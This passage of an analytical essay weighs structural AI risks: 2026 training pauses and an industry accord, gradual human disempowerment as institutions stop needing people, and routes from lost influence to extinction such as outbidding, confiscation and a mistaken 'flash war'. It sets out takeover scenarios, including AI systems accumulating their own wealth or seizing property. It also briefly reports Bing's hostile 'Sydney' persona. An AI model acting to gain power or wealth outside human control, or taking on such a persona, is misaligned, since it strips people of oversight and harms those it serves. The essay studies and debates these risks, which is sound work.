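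Anthropic took a more expensive step in November, when it postponed the first and costliest stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first. He said it would wait longer if they weren't ready by January, but would continue smaller research runs. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities, rather than a matching delay.

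| Measure | Alone or together | Binding | Cost to the company | Prompted by an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | Alone | Ended a voluntary promise | None | No |
| OpenAI's summer pause | Alone | No | Two weeks of some training, longer for one large run | Yes |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Alone | No | Several weeks of some training | Apparently |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Together, as employees | No | None so far | Partly |
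| Pledges to admit evaluators | Anthropic first, OpenAI matching | No | Some secrecy and staff time | Partly |
| OpenAI's September pause | Alone | No | Much of the work on its best models | Yes |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Alone | No | A planned product | No, by internal tests |
| White House accord | Together, six companies | No | Little | Not directly |
| Anthropic's November delay | Alone | No | At least six weeks | No, according to Amodei |

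All the measures that required a large sacrifice were unilateral, while the joint ones required little. None was binding. The fifth link would be much weaker if competitors accepted a large sacrifice together and kept to it, but nothing in the table comes close to that.

The pauses count against the idea that any delay immediately hurts a developer's competitive position. OpenAI stopped some of its most important work and remained a leading developer. But a single delay sets a developer back much less than the standing penalty in the previous section's model, because it doesn't compound from one cycle to the next. Most of the pauses also followed a company's discovery that its own systems were out of control. A company in that position may be acting entirely in its own interest, like an airline that grounds its planes after a crash, so these cases are little evidence of whether companies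 would hold back for the sake of others. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint, although it had lasted only a few days when UA.News reported it.

### What an agreement would need

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. This matches the role of visibility in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Evaluators inside the companies could help by revealing capabilities that a firm hasn't released, but only if their findings reach rivals or a regulator in time to affect their decisions.

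Competitors who agree to hold back may also break the law. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a conspiracy to restrict output or slow innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. According to the Center for AI Safety, plaintiffs have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. The White House accord states that its signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety thinks this could be the accord's most important sentence if it works as such a waiver.

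The antitrust worry has some substance, because a slowdown could suit the leading companies. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, argues that these companies already have the teams and committees the accord describes, so turning it into law would mainly burden smaller rivals. It reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has called their safety campaign a strategy to lock out competitors. If the critics are right, the leaders have a selfish reason to agree, which makes an agreement more likely but gives outsiders less reason to welcome it.

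AI Central also complained that the accord set no deadlines, but the companies have since accepted some. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. A missed deadline would at least be visible, but the accord still has no penalties.

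Amodei now wants federal law to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, because he thinks only legislation can ensure that all companies comply. President Trump has opposed this approach and, Homeland Security Newswire reports, rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. An American law would not bind Chinese developers. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law. Homeland Security Newswire also cites the precedent of the 1975 Asilomar conference, after which scientists accepted limits on DNA research, but those scientists weren't competing for a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

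### Slowing training and slowing replacement

Nearly all of these measures concern the training, testing or release of the most advanced models. While OpenAI pauses, an insurer can still replace its claims staff with last year's model, and the battery company's board can still decide to stop reviewing its software's decisions. Slower development of the most advanced models would delay the first link of the structural chain for jobs that today's systems can't do, but it wouldn't change employers' incentive to automate other jobs.

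The race models offer less hope here too. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back because a disaster would end their own profits, and without that risk, the model predicts that they race. An employer who automates a department usually expects higher profits, while the loss of human influence is gradual and falls on everyone. An agreement to keep people in their jobs or in charge of decisions would also need millions of employers to take part, whereas six companies can meet in one room at the White House. Governments solve problems of that size through laws, such as limits on working hours, rather than by asking every firm for a promise.

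"Pacing the Frontier" comes closest to addressing the replacement of people by AI, because its signatories are worried about the automation of their own work, AI research. The controls in the White House accord could also keep some people in oversight roles at the companies that build AI. Neither limits what those companies' customers do with AI.

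## How institutions stop depending on people

An insurer that replaces its claims staff with AI saves their wages. It also stops needing them, so they can no longer influence it by striking, leaving for a competitor or refusing to cheat a customer out of a payment. The government also needed the taxes they paid, which gave it a reason to keep them healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they need people in such ways. Nobody designed this form of control, and it would weaken without anyone deciding to abolish it, as a side effect of many employers replacing their staff with AI.

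### Six claims

Their argument consists of six claims:

1. The economy, the state and other large systems give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways: explicitly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
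4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems influence each other, so a loss of alignment in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If they all drift together, people will become disempowered, and perhaps eventually unable to feed themselves.

The argument depends most on implicit control, which is hard to notice because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, we have never seen a society without it. A dictator who cares nothing for his subjects still has a reason to stop an epidemic, because he needs workers and soldiers. If machines did the work and the fighting, he would lose that reason.

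A citizen who loses her job keeps her vote, but explicit control such as voting would also weaken, because much of it relies on people being needed. A boycott requires customers with money, a strike requires workers who are hard to replace, and a court order requires somebody to enforce it.

The claim about bad rewards is close to Christiano's worry about measurable targets. A tobacco company with human staff already has reasons to mislead the public, and with better AI it could do so more effectively.

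### Wages and spending

In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour and about 70 per cent is consumer spending. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures to show that the economy mainly consists of people producing things for other people. Workers earn wages and spend them, and firms compete for that spending. If AI did most of the work, workers would lose most of that income, and without redistribution on an unprecedented scale they could buy much less.

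However, consumers don't live on wages alone. Even if workers spent all their pre-tax pay, wages would cover only 60 of the 70 points of consumer spending. The rest has to come from sources such as profits, pensions, state benefits and borrowing. In principle, an economy could serve human customers without any human workers, if people received the proceeds and could keep them.

Workers also influence the economy by refusing certain jobs. A company with a bad reputation may struggle to recruit good chemists, but it could easily use competent AI systems instead. The law adds to the incentive to use AI, because employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people and face few equivalent costs for AI.

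Expecting automation can speed up the change. A student who expects software to translate contracts soon won't spend years learning to do it, and a firm that expects the same won't train her. If the software then arrives late, there will be fewer translators, so the firm will need the software even more.

Wages might give no warning that institutions will soon stop depending on workers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse shortly before AI can do every task. Before the collapse, workers whose pay had risen for ten years would have little reason to protest.

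Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, through electrification and the arrival of computers. A sceptic could reasonably expect it to survive AI too, but the past figures don't settle the question, because earlier machines couldn't do most of the new jobs they created, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI will.

### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need was a major reason states became more responsive to their citizens. A state that wanted a productive workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. According to Kulveit and colleagues, autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

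Even a totalitarian government needs human police, who can refuse orders. It can't harm the population too badly without also harming the families of its own officers. AI could remove these restraints by doing the surveillance and, in time, the fighting. Governments would be reluctant to go without such systems while rival states were adopting them.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could keep voting and holding formal authority while automated processes have the actual power. In this scenario, institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions, and the loss becomes irreversible.

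The last step needs more support, because people can often relearn a skill or hire someone who has it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain influence. By this test, a parliament that lets software draft its laws hasn't permanently lost its power if it can still reject the drafts and hire lawyers to write new ones. The paper adds that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment at all.

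### Lessons from oil states

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get much of their income from rents such as oil revenue rather than from taxing their citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) use these states to predict how governments and companies would behave once AI could replace most workers. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. Oil weakens the first reason, and AI could weaken both, since it could also replace soldiers and officials. Unlike oil, AI would not run out, so governments would have less reason to prepare for needing their people again.

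Drago and Laine mostly expect a small group of people to do very well at everyone else's expense, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think even this group might lose influence, because it too would rely on AI to make decisions too fast and complicated for people to follow.

The comparison with oil is imperfect because an oil field stays valuable if its owner does nothing, while an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals. If competition pushed the price of AI down, the largest profits might go to the owners of land and power stations instead. Even then, a government could live on taxes from those owners and have no need for a skilled workforce.

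Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, the Democratic Republic of the Congo about a third from mining, and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent from oil. Drago and Laine say the curse is taking hold when rich countries' accounts look more like those of these three countries. But the share alone is a poor warning sign, because Norway and Congo get similar shares of their revenue from resources, yet Norwegians are among the richest and healthiest people in the world while most Congolese live in extreme poverty.

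Drago and Laine explain Norway's case by pointing out that it was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively high levels of democracy did not. Political scientists still dispute whether oil harms democracy in general. Some who think it does find the effect only since about 1980, after governments had captured income that previously went to foreign companies. This timing fits the argument about incentives, which concerns where a government gets its income rather than whether the country has oil.

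Oman is a harder case for the argument, because it was not a democracy. It had about the same resource income per person as Equatorial Guinea between 1995 and 2014, slightly over $8,000 a year, and each country had kept one ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 deaths per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, argue that Oman's rulers feared an organised movement that wanted to overthrow the government, and used schools and clinics to reduce its support.

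To test this explanation more widely, Eibl and Hertog compared oil-rich states that faced such movements with those that did not. In the 15 years after a threat began, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the threatened states, and inequality in health care and education was lower. The results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements had no such effect, which makes sense if a government can't easily buy off people who want to leave. Threats also did not improve welfare in countries without oil, where governments had less money to spend.

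A government can treat people well without needing their work, but it may do so only if it fears them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to let governments stop unrest before it becomes dangerous. Drago and Laine make the same point and add that a government that is generous out of fear can stop being generous once it feels safe. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to outlast the original threat, partly because cutting them would give opponents a cause to rally around. That protection would also weaken if opponents could no longer organise.

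Oman's rulers provided welfare because, unlike a parliament, it let them keep control of policy. Omanis became much healthier but gained little say in policy. This counts against the prediction that unneeded people will be left in misery, but it fits the prediction that they will lack influence.

Retired people in rich democracies are a better example of a group that has kept its influence after it stopped working. They vote, receive pensions and often get the policies they want. Children and people with severe disabilities also have extensive rights, although many of them will never pay much tax, so societies don't grant rights simply in exchange for work. But these groups live among workers who love them or expect to grow old, and the state still needs those workers. None of these examples, including Norway and Oman, shows what would happen if the state needed hardly anyone.

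### Culture without human hosts

Culture has depended on people, even though nobody employs them to believe things. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and stories as variants that spread from person to person. Some spread because they help people, as a good recipe does, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Both kinds have always needed human hosts, so an ideology that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear when that community fails. This limits the damage, though terrible beliefs can still persist if they do not destroy their followers.

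If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on much of a culture, an idea could spread without people passing it on, and survive even if it harmed every person who encountered it. Ideas might also change too quickly for people to learn to resist the dangerous ones, the way many have learned to distrust spam.

Kulveit and colleagues offer an early example of a pattern passing from one AI system to another through human culture. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations and newspapers wrote about them, so Sydney entered the training text of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, would take on a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney became famous because people were curious about it, and companies now usually modify their chatbots to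 keep it from returning, which shows that people can suppress such a pattern when they want to.

### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using a healthy system to repair an unhealthy one can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and supported people who had lost their jobs, people who once paid taxes would depend on the state for their income, so the state would gain power over them just as it stopped needing them. Letting the state protect culture from harmful AI content would give it power over what people read. Giving voters more power over the state would help only as long as the culture that shaped their opinions remained healthy.

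Companies can also use their wealth to weaken the other systems deliberately. Tobacco companies spent decades influencing lawmakers and public opinion. Firms that profit from replacing people could do the same, and would have more money for it as they replaced more people.

Whether such losses run out of control depends on how much of each loss passes to the next system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI directly costs people 10 points of influence over the economy. Each point lost there costs them $k$ points of influence over the state, and each of those costs them a further $k$ points in the economy. If $k$ is less than 1, the total loss in the economy is

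$$10 + 10k^2 + 10k^4 + \dots = \frac{10}{1-k^2}$$

and the loss in the state is $k$ times that. The last row of the table assumes that people win back a quarter of each loss before it spreads.

| Points passed on for each point lost ($k$) | Share won back | Total loss in the economy | Total loss in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 13 | 7 |
| 0.9 | None | 53 | 47 |
| 1.1 | None | Everything | Everything |
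| 1.1 | A quarter | 23 | 19 |

Systems can therefore make each other worse without causing a total collapse. When $k$ is 0.5, the damage stays close to the original 10 points. When $k$ is 1.1, each loss causes a larger one until no influence remains, unless people resist and win back more than about 9 per cent of each loss. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate $k$ or the strength of resistance, so their examples show that losses can spread but not that they would spread without limit.

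### Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route to catastrophe. It contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some event makes it collapse beyond recovery.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust anything they read can't cooperate on repairs. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

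This story differs from gradual disempowerment in two ways. Several of the harms come from criminals and governments misusing AI, so it doesn't depend on institutions ceasing to need people. It also ends with institutions breaking down, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account, institutions might work better than ever, with less crime and faster services, but no longer serve the people who live under them.

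Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived and recovered from past collapses of civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but weak evidence that its damage could be irreversible, because most of those economies and supply chains recovered. She calls for simulations to test how the harms would interact.

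### Resistance and conflict

The most detailed criticism of both accounts is *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), by Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences. He objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. He says the societies they depict slide towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, although new technologies have repeatedly provoked revolts.

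His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He expects AI to set "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the technology, against people who have lost work or freedom to it. Many who lose jobs this time will be skilled professionals, who may organise better than the weavers did.

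Jedlička also stresses that people act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A prediction about AI can instead prevent what it predicts, by alarming people enough to stop it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development. By his definition, the pauses and appeals of 2026 don't yet amount to one, but they show developers and their employees responding to what they fear AI will become.

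He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over how companies use AI. He therefore thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely.

The charge about feedback is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating harm shows temporary recoveries as a zigzag line, and she mentions that stabilising feedback can contain a problem until it passes a threshold. She also includes resistance, but it makes things worse, because when citizens object to surveillance, their government watches them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI removes stabilising feedback. They say that past societies eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, and that this limit existed because those societies were made up of people.

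Jedlička is more convincing when he says that neither account explains who would resist, when, or with what success. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt mainly to argue that an AI-equipped state could prevent it. That may be true of a state whose police are already machines, but it has little bearing on the decades before then, when the state would still depend on people who could refuse to build or operate the machines.

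Timing also affects how to interpret Jedlička's examples. The Luddites lost, and he acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Hollywood's writers did better in 2023. Their strike won limits on the use of AI in their work because the studios still needed them. It is evidence that people can resist, and that resistance is strongest before employers can do without them. People who recognise the danger early could use their bargaining power to obtain laws that outlast it, but if they wait until unemployment is high, they may have little of that power left.

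Conflict could also make the outcome worse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives political instability and social breakdown after mass unemployment as an example of a second-order harm from AI. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the people in power for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His criticism is a reason to think a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but it does not show that opposition would preserve human influence.

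Differences between countries offer only limited protection. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a country that limits AI to keep its people influential may fall behind economically, which would leave the most power with countries whose people have the least influence. How serious this is depends on how much the country would lose economically, which they don't estimate.

### What the evidence shows so far

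The labour market is an obvious place to look for signs that institutions are starting to need people less. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and that point is just as important. If AI were already making workers in general unnecessary, the shortfall in employment should extend well beyond young people in certain occupations.

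The 19 per cent gap compares these young people's employment with that of their peers, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of them lost their jobs. The gap would be just as large if their employment had stayed the same while their peers' rose by 23 per cent. The gap by itself also doesn't prove that AI caused it, because exposed occupations may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, such as how many people firms hired a few years earlier.

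The result does fit the prediction that firms will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. An employer can hire fewer beginners for years and still rely heavily on its experienced staff. But because beginners become experienced staff, the employer may later have too few senior workers and automate their work too. Evidence for this would include less training in the jobs exposed to AI and, later, a shortage of senior workers. So far, the employment gap fits a temporary fall in hiring equally well.

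Even large job losses would be only an indirect measure of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. For states, they suggest looking at how complicated laws have become and whether voting still changes policy. Employment figures don't capture any of this, since a company could keep all its staff while they approved whatever its software recommended.

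Two studies give some reason to worry about that. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through. Jedlička cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. Neither result shows that people have lost influence over an institution, since the testers were checking someone else's code and the robots weren't advising anyone.

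Following an AI system's advice is not always a loss, either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with language models, distinguishes disempowerment from deference. A traveller who lets an AI choose her train defers to it but still gets where she wants to go. She would be disempowered if she let an AI write to her sister and sent a message that went against her own values. *Who's in Charge?* suggests a way that many such cases could add up to gradual disempowerment. Teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone by producing work faster or more cheaply, even if that work reflects human values less well. The economy would then drift away from what people want even while they kept their jobs.

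## Whether lost influence leads to extinction

Anyone arguing that lost influence would lead to extinction has to explain how it would cause hunger, thirst, poisoning or war, and why that would kill everyone on Earth. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that extinction is plausible, since keeping people alive and well takes a substantial share of the world's resources. Critch's Production Web stories end in extinction, but they include only a single sentence on what kills everyone.

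### Two households

Under relative disempowerment, a family in a country where AI does nearly all the work would live on dividends and a government payment, and could afford more than a doctor can today. Crime would be low and public services quick. The parents would still vote, but the politicians they elected would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. The family would have plenty of books and films. Kulveit and colleagues compare this cultural life to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them.

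Under absolute disempowerment, the same family has endless entertainment, because AI has made mental work cheap, but struggles to pay for bread and heating. The parents can't understand the laws they live under without AI's help, and the police stop protests before they begin.

A family could fall into the second condition even while its income rose. If its income doubled while food and energy prices rose fivefold, its full income could buy only 40 per cent as much food and energy as before. Whether the family went hungry would depend on how much of its income it used to spend on them.

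| Share of income spent on food and energy before | Share needed to buy the same amount afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 100% |
| 60% | 150% |

A family that used to spend less than a quarter of its income on food and energy would have more left for everything else than before, while one that used to spend 60 per cent would have to cut its food and energy consumption by at least a third. The same price rise could therefore leave one household better off and another starving. If prices kept rising faster than income, the better-off household would eventually be in trouble too. With income growing by 3 per cent a year and food and energy prices by 8 per cent, a family that starts by spending 10 per cent of its income on food and energy would need all of it for them after about 49 years.

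### Outbidding people for land and energy

Kulveit and colleagues think prices might rise this way because AI-run firms would compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, and might use them more profitably. Trammell writes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the price of a typical American house would currently buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, but that land might eventually become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world.

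The usual reply is that a small share of an enormous economy is still a lot. If the economy grew 1,000-fold and people's share fell to 1 per cent, they would be ten times as rich as humanity is today. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises the possibility that even a tiny amount of redistribution, with some private charity, would let the poor live in luxury.

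This reply works well for goods that the economy can make more of, such as clothes and medicines, but much less well for land. Suppose people receive 1 per cent of all income and spend all of it on land, while AI-run firms spend a fifth of theirs. People would get only about 5 per cent of the land. They might survive on that if technology let them grow far more food per acre. That is quite possible in such an advanced economy, but the economy's size doesn't guarantee it.

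The outcome also depends on whether the firms want the same land as people. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) argues that humanity's long-term survival will depend on how fiercely AI systems compete with each other and how far their needs overlap with human needs. AI systems might find it easier to expand into places people don't use than to fight people or price them out of energy.

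Kulveit and colleagues describe a second way that necessities could become unavailable. As people's share of spending shrinks, companies might stop making goods for them and abandon the supply chains, because serving AI-run firms is more profitable. But one market doesn't shrink just because another grows. If eight billion people could still pay what they pay for bread today, and flour and electricity cost no more, they would support as many bakeries as they do now, however large the computing industry became. Supply chains should therefore disappear mainly where customers have become poorer or inputs more expensive.

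A government could also keep necessities out of the auction by reserving farmland or rationing electricity, but that would protect people only while the government still had a reason to serve them.

### Whether owners would be safe

Someone who owns land gains when its price rises. If people own the machines and the land, the argument goes, they can stop working and live on the proceeds. Christiano, in *Machine intelligence and capital*, observes that once labour loses its value, the things that still have value are machines, land, natural resources and ideas. Their producers can probably own and control these things, whereas nobody can own a worker. In developed countries, owners of capital have historically received between 20 and 40 per cent of national income. Trammell similarly expects this share to approach 100 per cent if machines can do everything workers do.

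But humanity's wealth is unevenly divided. Trammell reports that about a quarter of Americans have zero or negative net worth, and that in 2022 about 42 per cent owned no stocks. Many poorer families' main asset is a house, which he considers a bad way to share in the gains from automation, because most of its value comes from the building or from being near other people, and neither helps produce computers or energy. Without wages, these families would depend on the state or on charity.

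Beren doubts that even the owners would keep their position. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within one or two centuries they had become a minor force at best. The new fortunes came from factories and railways, and owning farmland gave no automatic share in them. Diversifying wouldn't have solved the problem, because much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders could not easily invest in, as is true of start-ups today. Managers also know far more about a company than its shareholders do, so owners could lose practical control of an AI-run company long before they lost their shares.

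Small losses to newcomers also compound. Owners who lose 1 per cent of their share in each round of growth have half of it left after 69 rounds. Beren thinks they would in fact lose it much faster, because established owners probably capture less than half of the value that growth creates.

The aristocrats, however, lost their position to other people. Humanity as a whole could lose its share in the same way only if AI systems accumulated their own wealth, either legally or through human owners who no longer controlled it. Beren acknowledges that companies have little direct economic incentive to build fully independent systems, and recommends preventing such systems from emerging. The comparison is also a poor guide to extinction, because an aristocrat who lost influence peacefully could still live in comfort. Beren expects that in a peaceful transition, people would similarly live better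 than they do now for decades or even centuries while their share of the economy shrank towards zero.

Some aristocracies lost their position violently, and owners of AI companies might too. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi quotes several writers who doubt that today's property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligent AI. Oliver Habryka points out that property rights have not reliably survived changes of this size in the past. Eliezer Yudkowsky compares relying on them to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Shares are worth something because courts and police enforce the owner's rights. If AI systems ran the courts and police, and the state needed nothing from shareholders, shareholders would have little to bargain with.

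AI-run firms might defend property rights to keep their own property safe. This would give human owners some protection, but legal systems have often secured one group's property while letting officials take another's. A government could also take property legally, by setting taxes that human owners couldn't pay.

Whether confiscation could lead to extinction depends on who seizes the property. If AI systems seize it for their own purposes, the argument depends on misaligned agents after all. If a government or a few rich people seize it, those people are still alive. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical future in which a few immortal trillionaires control most of the universe's resources forever. That future would be extremely unequal, but people would still exist. High prices and confiscation could explain how billions of people starve, but an argument for extinction also has to explain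 why the last owners would die.

### Ruined farmland, water and air

Environmental damage could harm the owners too. In Critch's stories, industry gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines do not. Nobody owns the air, so a company can pollute it without having to outbid anyone, and a rich shareholder breathes much the same air as everyone else.

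Such damage would usually be slow and visible, though, and the factory owners would have every reason to stop it. Shulman expected governments with honest AI advisers to step in. He noted that the great powers already regulate companies, and even invade small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and he thought there were few enough of these powers to strike a bargain. He allowed that this might change if AI let tiny firms and small countries match the superpowers.

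This reply is strong as long as governments can still close a factory. It fails if people lose that ability before the damage comes, as in Critch's stories. The argument therefore requires that people lose the ability to shut the factories down before they realise they must. Even then, a few people could survive in sealed buildings, and they would die only if no person or machine could and would keep supplying them with air and food.

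### A war that starts by mistake

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* also describes a much faster route, which Critch calls a flash war. Two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each hopes to deter an attack by threatening to annihilate the other and its allies. In the first version, the systems retaliate automatically. One of them malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. In the second version, people watch the system's output and have public instructions to retaliate if they see an attack. The system malfunctions and misinforms them, and the war again kills everyone.

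Critch wants to show that the danger comes from deterring threats with threats, whoever gives the final order. But the two versions may not be equally likely, because only in the second can a person doubt a warning and break the sequence. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Critch acknowledges that more reliable detection would make a flash war less likely, and that such a war could also be called an accident.

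The second version also shows that a flash war doesn't require people to have lost their influence, since they build the system, adopt the policy and carry it out themselves. The war is a structural danger because it arises from distrust between two countries, but it could happen while people still held every important job. It belongs to the last link of the structural chain only if governments hand over so much of their defence that nobody can intervene in time.

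One commenter on Critch's post described how that could happen even with AI systems that sincerely tried to serve their governments. Leaders see the systems do well at many tasks and wrongly assume they are also good at military strategy. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats, believing these are safe. When a threat fails to deter, the leaders can't stop the fighting because it moves too fast, or they decide the AI is still their best hope of winning. Shulman thought it implausible that governments would irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems so bad at forecasting the result. The commenter answered that governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before, and that fear of a rival could make them skip the necessary tests.

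Critch also mentions a slower war, in which each side reluctantly builds more and more lethal robots to hunt the other's citizens until nobody is left. A slow war gives people more time to make peace. In all these stories Critch assumes that the war leaves no survivors, which is a much stronger claim than saying it would be the worst war in history.

### People who accept replacement

Most of the replies so far rely on powerful people wanting humanity to survive. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) argues that some of them will not care enough about this. He uses "successionism" to mean accepting a future in which everyone dies and machines replace humanity within our lifetimes.

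Critch lists six reasons people might tolerate this change. Some people care only about their own goals or their own group, and others consider only the next few years. Some think humanity deserves punishment, for what it has done to the environment, for example. Others would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, for an AI they love, or for AI systems they regard as humanity's children. Critch expects between 1 and 10 per cent of people to tolerate the change, and thinks the process will make them more powerful until they die too.

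He describes a shift from a "human economy" to a "machine economy". The human economy consists of industries that serve people but not machines, such as health care, farming and education. The machine economy consists of industries that supply what machines need, such as mining, construction, utilities and freight. As the machine economy outgrows the human economy, he expects pollution, shortages or armed conflict to kill everyone. The AI systems could be perfectly obedient throughout, because the people giving the orders would not object to the result.

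Successionism therefore explains how extinction could happen even with an honest AI adviser, since a warning is no use if the person who receives it doesn't mind. But the outcome then depends both on competition and on some people knowingly letting everyone die, which is closer to misuse than to a coordination failure that every party regrets.

Critch's evidence is weak. He bases his estimate for AI developers, from over 1 per cent to perhaps 10 per cent, on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. Saying this to a colleague is very different from acting on it. Two of his six sources also don't fit his definition well. An executive who never thinks beyond next year hasn't foreseen human extinction, so she can't have accepted it, and a warning might well change her mind.

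Successionists would also have to overcome the majority. If they started with 5 per cent of the economy and the rest grew 5 per cent less in each cycle, they would need about 57 cycles to reach half. The people who control most of the world's wealth and armies would strongly oppose extinction and could intervene long before then, if they understood what was happening.

To prevent this outcome, Critch wants to strengthen the industries that serve people, so that large companies have a commercial interest in keeping us alive. When a reader asked how people could sustain such a policy without economic, political or military power, he replied that they must keep some of that power. His remedy therefore has to start before people lose their influence.

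### Whether something faster would come first

The same reader objected more generally to slow extinction. An economy advanced enough to squeeze people out would probably also have weapons that were hard to defend against. Even if developers had nominally solved the problem of controlling AI, someone would probably kill everyone with those weapons, deliberately or by accident, before industry could do it gradually.

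Critch agreed that if everyone were to die within about a decade, it would more likely happen by a fast route. But his forecast for the slow route extended to 2050, and he pointed out that extinction could become inevitable many years before the last person died.

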